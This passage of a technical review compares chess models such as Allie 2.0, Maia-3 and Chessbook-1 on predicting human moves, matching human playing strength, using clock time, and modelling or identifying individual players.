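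Siu and Istead's May 2026 test used a model from 2023. They chose it because an observer had reported in 2023 that newer GPT models often produced illegal moves. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so this is an outdated reason for leaving out newer ones. The result shows that a model can learn a good deal about human chess from text alone, but it doesn't show how well the models of 2026 would predict human moves.

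UniMaia combines a language model with an engine. It leaves the parameters of a Leela network unchanged and adds a second network, trained to adjust Leela's calculations according to a written description of the game. A user can ask in ordinary words for a player of a certain rating or for a particular opening. UniMaia matched 55.5% of human moves on Allie's test set, up from 41% for the Leela network alone. It was trained on about 67 million positions, compared with 9.1 billion for Maia-2. Features that a network learns in order to win, without seeing any human games, therefore seem useful for predicting human moves too.

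Siu and Istead trained a second version to also predict things such as resignations. It predicted the human move slightly less often but had a higher "expected accuracy", and they suggest that its probabilities were better calibrated. The higher score doesn't show this, because a model can also raise it by becoming overconfident.

### The leading models in October 2026

Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, far more than its predecessor, and was trained on games up to August 2026. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) compared it with Maia-3 and his own 199-million-parameter model, Chessbook-1. He used Lichess games from September 2026, after all three models' training data ended, so none of the models had trained on them.

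His first test had 4,000 blitz positions from each of seven rating bands, without the moves made in time trouble.

| Players | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1000 | 46.9% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| 1000 to 1400 | 53.3% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| 1400 to 1800 | 54.9% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| 1800 to 2200 | 59.1% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 2200 to 2400 | 61.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| 2400 to 2600 | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
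| Above 2600 | 63.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| All | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |

The overall differences are within the margin of error. Marcus has an interest in the outcome, but the results don't favor his model, which did worst in the lowest band. Maia-2 scored about 50% on the same positions, and Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched 24% to 40% of moves.

Likelihood gives almost the same result. The geometric mean probability of the move played was 27.9% for Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1. Weaker players were harder to predict. Allie 2.0's figure was 19.8% for players rated below 1000 (a perplexity of about five) and 33.5% for players above 2600 (a perplexity of about three).

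Allie 2.0 is about 70 times the size of Maia-3 but predicts these moves no better. Three models with different designs have reached nearly the same accuracy in most rating bands, as one would expect if they were close to the limit of how predictable these moves are. But all three were trained on Lichess games and receive much the same information about each position, so their similar accuracy may instead reflect information that they all lack.

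The differences between the models are clearer in ordinary play, without the filters. Marcus also drew 30,000 positions at random from all rated games, a third of them bullet, and kept the moves made in time trouble. Allie 2.0 was the most accurate in every rating band between 1000 and 2400. Its largest lead was among players rated 2200 to 2400, where it predicted 60.1% of moves, compared with 57.3% for Chessbook-1 and 56.4% for Maia-3. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, excluding positions in time trouble, and unlike the other two models, it doesn't receive the clock time as input.

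## Predicting human moves and playing at human strength

A model that predicts human moves can also play chess by making the moves it predicts. A model trained on players rated 1500 may play much better or worse than 1500, and its strength depends a lot on how it chooses a move from the probabilities it assigns.

### The likeliest move and the sampled move

Suppose a model has exactly the right percentages for the position in which 40% of players rated 1500 move a knight, 35% move a bishop and 25% push a pawn. Suppose also that the knight move keeps the game level, for an expected score of 50%, the bishop move is slightly worse, at 45%, and the pawn move loses a piece, at 25%. Players who reach this position then score 0.40 × 50 + 0.35 × 45 + 0.25 × 25 = 42% on average. A model that always chooses the most likely move will move the knight every time, so it will score 50% and never lose the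 piece that a quarter of the players it learned from lose here.

The advantage adds up over a game. If a player has a 5% chance of a serious mistake on each of 40 moves, and the mistake is never the most popular move, the player makes two per game on average and the model makes none. The model does worse than people when the most popular move is a mistake. If the knight move were the one that lost a piece, the model would lose a piece every time, and people only 40% of the time. Always choosing the most likely move therefore removes individual players' mistakes but makes widely shared ones more frequent.

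The alternative is to sample, choosing each move at random with the probability the model gives it. The pawn move then appears a quarter of the time, as it does among people. If the model's probabilities were exact in every position, its games would look just like people's and its strength would match theirs. But sampling also exposes the model's faults. Marcus gives the example of a model that puts 95% on the right move and 5% on weird blunders. It would predict very well but still blunder about twice in a 40-move game.

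A setting called temperature covers the range between the two methods. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.5 changes the three in the example to 46%, 36% and 18%. A temperature close to zero gives almost all the probability to the knight move.

Three of the Maia networks have their own accounts on Lichess, so anyone can compare their ratings with those of the players they learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest network, trained on players rated 1100 to 1199, appears to outperform them. From the weakest network to the strongest, ratings rise much less than they do among the players the networks were trained on. The strongest, trained on players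 rated 1900 to 1999, is rated clearly below 1950 at every speed except bullet. One player on the Lichess forum similarly guessed that the 1100 network plays at about 1400.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the weakest network's extra strength to averaging out individual mistakes. The strongest network presumably benefits too, but players rated 1900 also calculate, and a network that chooses moves without search can't fully make up for that. In bullet, people have little time to calculate, so the network loses less by not searching.

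### Models that outplay the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested how much averaging can help a model play better than the players in its training data. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023 by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They named the models ChessFormer, but these are unrelated to the Chessformer design behind Maia-3. Each model processed games as text, one character at a time, and was given no board, rules or player ratings.

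At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At higher temperatures, they lost this advantage over the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never played better than those players.

Sampling can't produce this effect, at least if every player contributes equally to the data in every position. A model trained to predict such data learns the average of the players' probabilities. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the right move in two positions out of three, and each goes wrong in a different one. Two of the three players are then right in every position, so the majority vote is always right.

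To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to compare the weakest model's moves in 100 low-temperature games with those it might have sampled. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, as expected if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

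They think the third model failed because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players in the dataset capped at 1500 chose the same move more often than players in the other two datasets. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes.

Another explanation is that 1500 was the limit for these models, since none of the three got far beyond it, whatever the data. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, point out that a model trained on move sequences must learn both to reconstruct the board and to choose a good move, and that these abilities need different training data. A small model that still loses track of pieces won't play at 1700, however well it combines the choices of the players it learned from.

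The ratings are approximate. Zhang and colleagues first had three levels of Stockfish play the Maia bots on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. They then rated each ChessFormer from 300 games against those levels. An error at either step carries over to the final rating, and Flick and colleagues found that engines' results don't always fit a single scale. A lead of about 450 points over players rated 1000 is too large for these problems to explain, but the 1300 model's lead of about 200 is less certain.

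### Search that stays close to the human policy

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia a small search, which could supply the calculation that strong players do and that averaging can't. Maia's predictions got worse, probably because the search rejected moves whose flaws people had missed.

Jacob and colleagues made search helpful by charging it a price for departing from the human policy. Let τ be the human policy, Q(a) the value that the search estimates for move a, and π the policy that the search ends up with. The search looks for the π that maximises

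Σ Q(a) · π(a) − λ · D(τ, π), where D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a))

The first term is the expected value of the move. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π gives little probability to moves that people often choose. λ sets the size of the penalty for divergence. AlphaZero's search already solves this problem approximately, so Jacob and colleagues didn't need a new algorithm for chess. They put Maia's policy into the usual search and varied a constant, c, that controls how strongly the search favours that policy. After n simulated moves, λ is about c/√n.

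The position with three moves shows what this does. On the scale from −1 to +1, the expected scores of 50%, 45% and 25% become values of 0, −0.1 and −0.5. With about 50 simulations, as in their experiments, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Knight | Bishop | Pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy, no search | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| c = 10 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| c = 2 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| c = 0.5 | 78% | 18% | 3% |

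The losing pawn move becomes rarer as c falls, but it doesn't vanish. A low temperature would have much the same effect here, because the best move is also the most popular. If the popular knight move were the mistake, a low temperature would make it more common, while the search would make it less common.

Jacob and colleagues tested three Maia networks, each on players at the rating it was trained for. The last row of the table shows how well the 1900 network with search scored against the same network without search, when both sampled their moves.

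| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Score of the 1900 network with search | – | 72.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |

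Search lowers accuracy when it is only loosely held to the policy's predictions, as it did in 2020, but when it keeps closer to them it raises accuracy slightly and playing strength a lot. At c = 2, the 1900 network with search predicts 1.1 percentage points more of the moves and scores 88% against the same network without search, equivalent to a rating lead of about 350 points. Perplexity also falls from 4.22 to 4.13, so search improves the probabilities given to the moves people played as well as the top choice.

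Search helped most with the players who probably calculate most. The best setting added only 0.2 points for players rated 1100. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points (with a standard error of about half a point) in games with fifteen minutes per player plus fifteen seconds per move. This fits the idea that the search stands in for human calculation. However, Jacob and colleagues didn't play the combined program against people, and its 350-point lead over a near-copy of itself may shrink against other opponents.

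Carlson (2026) found in *Matilda* that adding search still helps with a much better model, but only for the strongest players. His program takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers likeliest and has a separate engine score them. A small network then adjusts the moves' probabilities, having learned from data how much weight to give the engine's scores. The average penalty −log p fell by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess, by 4% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and by 22% for those above 3000. In blitz games alone, accuracy for players above 3000 rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

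Carlson trained otherwise identical versions without the engine's scores and found that the scores, not the extra training, produced the gains above 2800. The gains were largest where Maia-3's top predicted move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, which he takes as a sign of human calculation. But players who secretly use an engine would also avoid those moves. He excluded bots and accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, but he couldn't exclude undetected cheats.

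### Allie's adaptive search

A fixed number of simulations treats every move as equally hard, whereas people recapture a piece at once and stop to think when the game is in the balance. Allie predicts how long a person would think about each move, and its developers used this prediction to decide how much to search. The number of simulations is

N = c · t, rounded down

where t is the predicted thinking time in seconds and c is a constant (unrelated to the one above), which they set so that the average came to 50. If c were 10, Allie would run 10 simulations on a move that people make in one second, and 120 on a move that takes them twelve. The search uses Allie's own policy and its own estimate of who will win, both learned from human games, so no engine is involved.

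*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports a trial in which five programs played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. Three were versions of Allie that adapted to the opponent's rating: one sampled moves without search, one ran 50 simulations on every move, and one used the adaptive search. A fourth version of Allie always played the most likely move for a player rated 2500. The fifth program was Maia, using the network closest to the opponent's rating.

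The developers grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and estimated each program's rating from its results against each band. A program that matched its opponents' strength would have the same rating as they did. The table shows how far each program's rating was from its opponents' ratings, and its estimated rating against the lowest-rated and highest-rated groups.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
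|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well against weak players, as the theory predicts, but the version of Allie that used it scored only 11% against players rated above 2400. The version that always played the most likely move still lost three-quarters of its games against those players and was far too strong for beginners.

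The two searching versions used the same amount of computation on average, but the adaptive one performed 210 points better against players rated 2500. Deciding when to search more seems to matter a good deal. A strong player's result can depend on a few critical moves, and 50 simulations may be too few for those and more than enough for the rest.

The average gap of 49 points is probably close to the smallest that a trial of this size could detect. If each program played a fifth of the games, it played fewer than 200 against each group, and chance alone would typically shift each estimate by about 25 points. The adaptive version was still about 100 points too strong for the weakest players, so the search may have removed some of the mistakes the program was supposed to make against them.

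Players' comments were mostly positive. One wrote that Allie "makes human mistakes", unlike the absurd ones of the lowest Stockfish level. Others complained that Allie blundered late in the game and sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. All the players knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

### Strength in the October 2026 comparison

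Marcus compared Chessbook-1, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 and found almost no difference in how well they predicted moves in ordinary blitz positions, but large differences in how well each played at its intended strength. He built Chessbook-1 for the training games on the website Chessbook, and graded the models on his own scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Predicting human moves | Matching strength |
|---|---|---|
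| Chessbook-1 | 96 | 81 |
| Maia-3 | 85 | 56 |
| Allie 2.0 | 99 | 48 |

Maia-3 played too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength drifted from its target at both ends of the scale. The best predictor of human moves therefore got the worst grade for matching its target strength. Marcus designed his model to be a sparring partner of the right strength, so it isn't surprising that it did best on this measure. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

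Models can predict human moves equally well but differ greatly in playing strength. Suppose players make a serious mistake on 3% of their moves, and a model puts the figure at 5% but gets everything else right. Its perplexity would be only about 0.5% higher than with the correct figure, say 4.02 instead of 4.00, and its accuracy would be the same. But if it chooses moves by sampling from its predictions, it will make an average of two serious mistakes in a 40-move game, compared with 1.2 for people. A single mistake often decides a game between evenly matched players, so the model could lose many games because of an error that barely affects its prediction scores.

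### What it means to play at 1500

A rating describes results within one pool of players, so saying that a model "plays at 1500" is incomplete without naming the pool. The main pools differ in who plays in them and what their ratings mean.

| Pool | Who plays | Ratings near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Lichess | Users of one website, with a separate rating for each speed, and some bots | Carlson's test data included 105 verified people above 3000 |
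| FIDE, the international chess federation | People in official tournaments | Usually fewer than five people above 2800 |
| Engine lists | Programs playing one another | Stockfish above 4,000 on some lists |

The same rating can therefore mean different strengths on different scales. Allie's developers describe the adaptive version as having the strength of a grandmaster because it played about evenly with players rated 2500. The grandmaster title requires a FIDE rating of 2500, but these players' ratings were from Lichess. By the developers' figure, they were in the top 0.4% of the site's players, though many of them were presumably not grandmasters. In the Lichess forum thread, one player said that the 1100 network played like a 1400, and another answered that it played like an 1100 on FIDE's scale. The two may have agreed about its strength but used different scales.

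Even on one website, a network's rating can depend on the time control. A network without search plays equally good moves in one second or ten, while people play worse with less time. The same network can therefore be competitive in bullet but weaker against people in slower games, as the strongest Maia was, so a single rating for it would be misleading.

A program's estimated rating also depends on the strength of its opponents. The version of Allie that always played the most likely move didn't adapt to its opponents, yet its estimated rating was 1799 against players rated 1100 and 2260 against players rated 2500. This is partly because, against players rated 1100, a rating of 1799 corresponds to a score of 98.2% and a rating of 2260 to 99.9%, so one or two lost games in a hundred account for the whole difference. A program's rating is most reliable when it comes from games against opponents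 of about its own strength.

People may also behave differently against a bot. They can try a strange opening out of curiosity, or learn to repeat a winning game against a program that always answers the same way. Chessiverse, a website for playing against bots, cites users' freedom to play this way as a reason for setting its bots' ratings itself instead of letting them change with results. A revision described in Chessiverse's *Bots 3.0* was expected to raise the typical user's rating by about 200 points without any improvement in their play.

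Some programs have ratings that depend on a choice their raters made. ChessBenchLLM, a hobby project that rates language models at chess, ties its scale to Lichess's Classical ratings by having the models play Maia networks whose ratings it keeps fixed. It also assigns a rating of 400 to a program that moves at random, because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. This rating doesn't measure how well random moves would do against people, and it affects the rating of every weak model that plays the program.

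To support a claim that a model plays at 1500 in Lichess blitz, its developers would need to test it in blitz games on Lichess against people rated around 1500 who play as they would against anyone else. The model should score about half the points.

### How to judge whether play is human-like

Researchers have used at least four standards to judge whether a chess program plays like a human: whether it chooses the same moves as people, makes the same mistakes, plays at the same strength, and seems human to players. A program can meet one of these standards and fail another.

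A drawback of move-matching accuracy is that it rewards predicting people's moves rather than playing like them. If 40% of a group of players would move the knight in a given position, and 35% and 25% would choose two other moves, a program that always moves the knight matches a randomly chosen player 40% of the time. A program that chooses each move as often as the group does plays exactly like the group, but it matches a randomly chosen player only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%, of the time. Two randomly chosen players from the group would match each other at the same rate.

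Matching human playing strength is an even weaker test by itself, because a weakened engine can pass it. It is useful alongside accuracy or likelihood because it is sensitive to small errors in the probability of rare but serious mistakes. Counting mistakes is more direct, but a model could blunder as often as humans do and in different positions, so the comparison must also cover where the blunders happen.

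Li and Jiang define a human-like engine by the style, errors and consistency of a strong player. None of the usual scores measures consistency. A model that samples from the habits of all players rated 1500 may attack like one of them on one move and defend like another on the next. Every move would be typical of the group, but the whole game might not resemble any one player's.

A human opponent might notice this, so it makes sense to ask players, but their impressions aren't very reliable. Allie's opponents complained about its blunders late in the game, the phase in which it predicted human moves most accurately. Allie may have made more late blunders than people do, or its opponents may have been less forgiving of a bot than of a person who made the same mistake. Allie's developers suggest an experiment in which players don't know whether they face a program or a person of similar rating,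 which would remove the second possibility.

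## Time pressure and individual style

A model that receives only the board and the players' ratings has to make the same prediction in a given position whether the player has five minutes left or five seconds, and for every player with the same rating. Game records also include the clock reading after each move and the name of each account, which a model could use to improve its predictions.

### Do people think longest where it helps most?

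Grandmasters' fast moves tend to be better than their slow ones, probably because players slow down when they are struggling. But slowing down makes sense only if more thought would lead to a better move. A position can be very hard to judge and still not be worth extra time if all the options are about equally good. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether online players spend their time where it improves their moves most.

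For each position, they ran two Stockfish searches. A search to depth 1 stood in for the move a player would make without calculating, and a search to depth 15 for the move a player would find by calculating well. They evaluated both moves at depth 15, converted the evaluations into chances of winning, U, and took the difference:

ΔU = U(move after the deep search) − U(move after the shallow search)

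In one example, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that the capture lets the opponent force checkmate, and offers a trade of queens instead. If the capture left a 5% chance of winning and the trade a 50% chance, the difference, ΔU, would be 0.45. When both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero because the extra calculation doesn't improve the choice.

The data were 12.5 million Lichess games from 2019 in 11 time controls. In every time control, players took longer over positions with a higher ΔU. As ΔU rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among higher-rated players. This pattern held when a model trained on weaker players' moves replaced the depth-1 search, so shallow Stockfish's resemblance to strong players doesn't fully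 explain it. But within a game, the correlation between ΔU and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time has other causes.

Players can't know ΔU before they calculate, so Russek and colleagues also computed an expected value. They assumed a player has a range of possible values in mind for each of five candidate moves, centred on the shallow evaluation and wider where the deep search changes that evaluation a lot. The more the ranges overlap, the more likely thinking is to change the choice. This measure predicted thinking times better than ΔU did. Players took longer over positions with a high expected value even when the deep search confirmed the first choice. The measure still depends on players being able to tell which of their first impressions are unreliable, since the width of each range comes from the deep search.

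Thinking also uses up clock time, which lowers a player's chance of winning. The researchers estimated this reduction from the share of games that players went on to win with a given position and a given time left. It grew faster than the thinking time, and it was larger when less time remained. As ΔU rose, people thought for longer, but by smaller and smaller amounts, as would a player who weighed the reduction correctly. People were slowest with an intermediate amount of time left, whereas such a player would speed up steadily as the clock ran down. This difference is probably because people play prepared moves quickly at the start.

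People therefore tend to spend extra time in the right positions, but not necessarily the right amount. The estimated harm from time pressure may also be too high, because players often run short of time because they find the game difficult, and some of them would have lost even with more time.

### A network that receives the clock

Anderson and colleagues found that blunder rates rise steeply in the last ten seconds of a player's time. Most developers of human-move models have left such moves out. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) includes them and gives the network clock time as an input.

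Two networks of 23 million parameters use Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3, with four tokens added to the 64 for the squares: one for the time control, one for each player's remaining time, and one for how long the last eight moves took. Both were trained on the same 1.8 billion positions, but one received the real times and the other received constants in their place. The test used about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, after the end of the training data.

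| Share of starting time left | With the clock | Without the clock | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.58 |
| 20% to 50% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.81 |
| 5% to 20% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 1.15 |
| Under 5% | 59.1% | 56.6% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.2% | 55.5% | 0.73 |

Adding the clock helps most in severe time trouble, but only about 3% of the test positions are in that group, so they account for roughly a tenth of the overall gain. The rest comes from positions with more time left, probably partly because the network without the clock can't distinguish a bullet game from a rapid one. Both networks predict moves better in time trouble than with ample time, presumably because time trouble comes late in the game, when moves are easier to predict.

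Dziwniel and Lu repeated the comparison with three shorter training runs of each network. The average gain was 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in severe time trouble, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The gain also rose with rating, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 to 0.91 for those rated 2100 to 2500. Stronger players may adapt to the clock in more regular ways, which would make the effect easier for a network to learn.

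The clock matters more for how well the networks play. People's moves lost an average of 60 centipawns with ample time and 136 in severe time trouble. In severe time trouble, the average loss for moves sampled from the network given the clock reading was within 1.4 centipawns of the human figure. The other network, which had learned one level of play averaged over all clock readings, was slightly too weak when players had plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns too strong in severe time trouble.

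Clock information also helps predict how long a player will think. Players with under 5% of their time left took an average of 1.2 seconds to move. The network that was given the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, while the one without it predicted 3.1 seconds. A bot that paced its moves using the 3.1-second prediction would often lose on time.

A larger version, with 79 million parameters, predicted 56.8% of all test moves, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3, and led by 4.9 percentage points in severe time trouble. Much of this lead comes from testing Maia-3 on kinds of positions excluded from its training. The lead was 0.4 points on blitz positions filtered as in Maia-3's own tests. The comparison did not include Allie 2.0 or Chessbook-1, which also receive clock information as input.

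### Changing the clock on a fixed board

The positions people reach in time trouble differ from the ones they reach earlier, so a network could appear to respond to the clock when it is really responding to the board. To rule this out, Dziwniel and Lu took 183,426 positions in which the human player really was short of time, and changed only the network's clock and recent-tempo inputs. The blunder rates for the positions with under 5% of the time left were as follows:

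| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock, real times | 11.4% |
| Network with the clock, inputs changed to ample time | 9.0% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |

Because the board is the same in every row, the difference between 11.4% and 9.0% comes entirely from the time inputs. Without them, the network blunders too rarely. In a separate sample, the blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% to 8.8% as the researchers lowered the clock reading from full to 2%.

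A heading in the paper describes the blunders as "clock-caused", which is true of the network's blunders. The 9.0% is the network's predicted blunder rate with more time. The records don't show whether the human players would have blundered at that rate, because nobody gave them more time.

The prediction could be wrong because a low clock is also a sign of other problems. Suppose some players run short of time because they have misunderstood the position, and would blunder however long they thought. The network learns that low clocks go with blunders, whatever the reason. Changing its clock input then removes both the effect of haste and the sign of misunderstanding, while giving the players more time would remove only the haste, so their blunder rate would stay above 9.0%. As with the grandmasters' thinking times, only an experiment with randomly assigned time limits could separate the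 effect of haste from that of misunderstanding. The researchers write that their results describe models fitted to Lichess data "rather than human behavior itself".

### Models of a single player

A model of all players rated 1500 mixes many people's habits. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead modeled 400 individual Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000. For each player, they took the Maia network for players rated 1900, continued training it on that player's games alone, and compared the result with the Maia network nearest the player's rating. They had not expected the personal models to work much better than a model of the whole rating group.

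| Games the player had played | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 5.2 |

The network probably learned chance patterns in the sample instead of the player's habits when it had only 1,000 games. With 20,000 or more, fitting the model to the player improved accuracy at least as much as moving from the original Maia to Allie did. According to Microsoft Research, some personal models reached 65% accuracy.

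The personal models' gain persisted throughout the game, so it didn't come only from memorized openings. These figures exclude the first 10 plies, and by ply 30 only 0.02% of the positions had occurred in the training games. The gain also held for moves of every quality, from the best to the worst. Early attempts to model grandmasters in the same way brought smaller gains.

The researchers also used the models to identify who had played a set of games. They ran all 400 models on the same games and picked the player whose model correctly predicted the most moves. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time.

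| Moves used | 10 games | 30 games | 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| From ply 10 | 47% | 81% | 95% |
| From ply 30 | 11% | 26% | 55% |

An advantage of five percentage points in accuracy can single out one person among 400, given enough games. Suppose 100 games provide 3,000 moves, and the right model predicts 55% of them while the others predict 50%. The right model then predicts about 1,650 moves correctly, compared with 1,500 for each of the others. Chance typically shifts each total by about 27, so the right model nearly always has the highest total. With ten games it leads by only 15, and chance shifts each total by about 9, so at least one of the other 399 will often beat it.

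Using only blunders raised the accuracy from 98.3% to 98.9%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that people differ more in their mistakes than in their good moves. The position constrains good moves, while there are many ways to go wrong. A teaching program could use this to find mistakes that one player makes regularly but others of the same rating don't.

### Recognising players directly

Fitting a network to every candidate is slow and takes thousands of games per person. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, borrowed a method from software that recognises speakers by their voices. Their network takes the boards before and after each of a player's moves in a game and turns them into a list of 512 numbers, called a vector. It is trained to produce similar vectors for games by the same player and dissimilar ones for games by different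 players. A player's vector is the average of the vectors of their games. To identify an unknown player, the program finds the known player whose vector points in the most similar direction.

The network was trained on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. In the tests, it received 100 games by the unknown player and 100 by each candidate.

| Candidates | Moves used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 400 amateurs | From move 15 | 95% |
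| 2,844 amateurs | All | 98% |
| 2,844 amateurs | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 amateurs | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 top-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% |

The personal models had correctly identified only 55% of the 400 players from the earlier study when the first moves were left out. The new method worked equally well for people whose games weren't in its training data. It still identified players correctly 93% of the time when all of them were rated around 1900, so it wasn't relying mainly on differences in skill.

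The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks, since a simple comparison of the players' first five moves identified them correctly 93% of the time. People repeat the same openings. Leaving out the first moves weakens this clue but doesn't remove it, because an opening affects the pawn structure and the placement of the pieces long afterwards. Even without the first moves, the players' vectors grouped by favourite opening.

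The researchers also split individual players' games with White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, a player's two sets of games were as far apart as those of two different people. Much of what the network recognises therefore seems to be the kind of position a player aims for, rather than how the player handles a given position. The personal models are better evidence of individual decisions, because they are compared on how well they predict moves in the same positions.

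### Twenty games instead of 5,000

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have completed 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes Maia4All, a model designed to imitate individual players from far fewer games. It builds on Maia-2, which represents each rating group by a vector. The researchers first chose very active players at every level as prototypes, gave each one a separate vector, and trained the whole network on their games. For a new player, another network finds the prototypes with the most similar play, and the program averages their vectors. It then adjusts only that average to fit the new player's games.

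Given about 20 games by each new player, Maia4All correctly predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2 and 51.3% for the nearest Maia. Maia-2 reached 51.9% when fitted directly to the same games, so most of the gain depends on Maia4All's prototypes. With 500 games, Maia4All reached 53.7%.

Tang and colleagues' method gained 1.8 points from 20 of a player's games. They describe it as 250 times more efficient than the personal models, which needed 5,000 games for the same gain. But the personal models kept improving, gaining 5.2 points with 40,000 games, so 20 games are probably too few to learn most of what there is to learn about a player.

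The network that matches players to prototypes can also identify individual players. Given about 20 games by one player, it picked the right person from a pool of 1,100 in 89% of cases. The pool consisted of the prototype players, whose other games were in the training data, so the network would probably be less accurate with players whose games it had not trained on.

### Separating style from strength

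A vector fitted to a player may reflect only the player's strength. In Maia-2, a personal vector could improve predictions just by placing the player more precisely within a 100-point rating band. When Tang and colleagues plotted the starting vectors of new players, the vectors formed a line from the weakest player to the strongest.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the gain should be largest for players above 2000, whom Maia-2 groups into one wide band. But one version of Maia4All, fitted to about 2,500 games per player, improved on Maia-2 by only 1.1 points for players above 2000, compared with about 2.2 points for players below 2000.

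Carlson tried to separate style from skill. He started from a model that already accounts for the players' ratings, left it unchanged, and gave each player a vector of 32 numbers that could only adjust the model's predictions. He then checked how well a linear formula could recover a player's rating from the vector. The formula explained 12% of the variation in ratings among players rated 1000 to 2500, and 16% among those above 2500. A more flexible formula might recover more.

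After most of the effect of strength was removed, the personal vector improved predictions only slightly. For players rated 1000 to 2500, it lowered the average penalty −log p by 1.1%. The reduction was 1.4% for the weakest players and 0.3% for those just below 2500, perhaps because strong players agree more about which moves are reasonable. For players above 2500, the reduction was 0.4%, mostly from the opening, and the share of moves predicted correctly hardly changed.

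Players also showed less personal style when they were short of time. For players rated above 2500, the style vector improved predictions by 0.6% when they had more than a minute left, but made predictions 0.3% worse when they had less than ten seconds.

With so little data on most players, learning quickly makes it harder to separate style from strength. A player's vector that started from zero began to help after about 60 of their moves, or roughly two games. When Carlson started it from the average vector for the player's rating range, as Maia4All does, it helped at once. But the linear formula could then explain 48% of the variation in players' ratings, four times as much as before.

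### Measuring style without matching moves

A person may choose different moves in the same position, so a model could capture someone's style and still miss many of their moves. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, looked for a measure that allows for this. They fitted a vector in Maia-2 to each of 16 elite players, from José Raúl Capablanca to Viswanathan Anand. This raised the average accuracy of move prediction only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and adding a search of 100 simulations lowered it to 26.3%.

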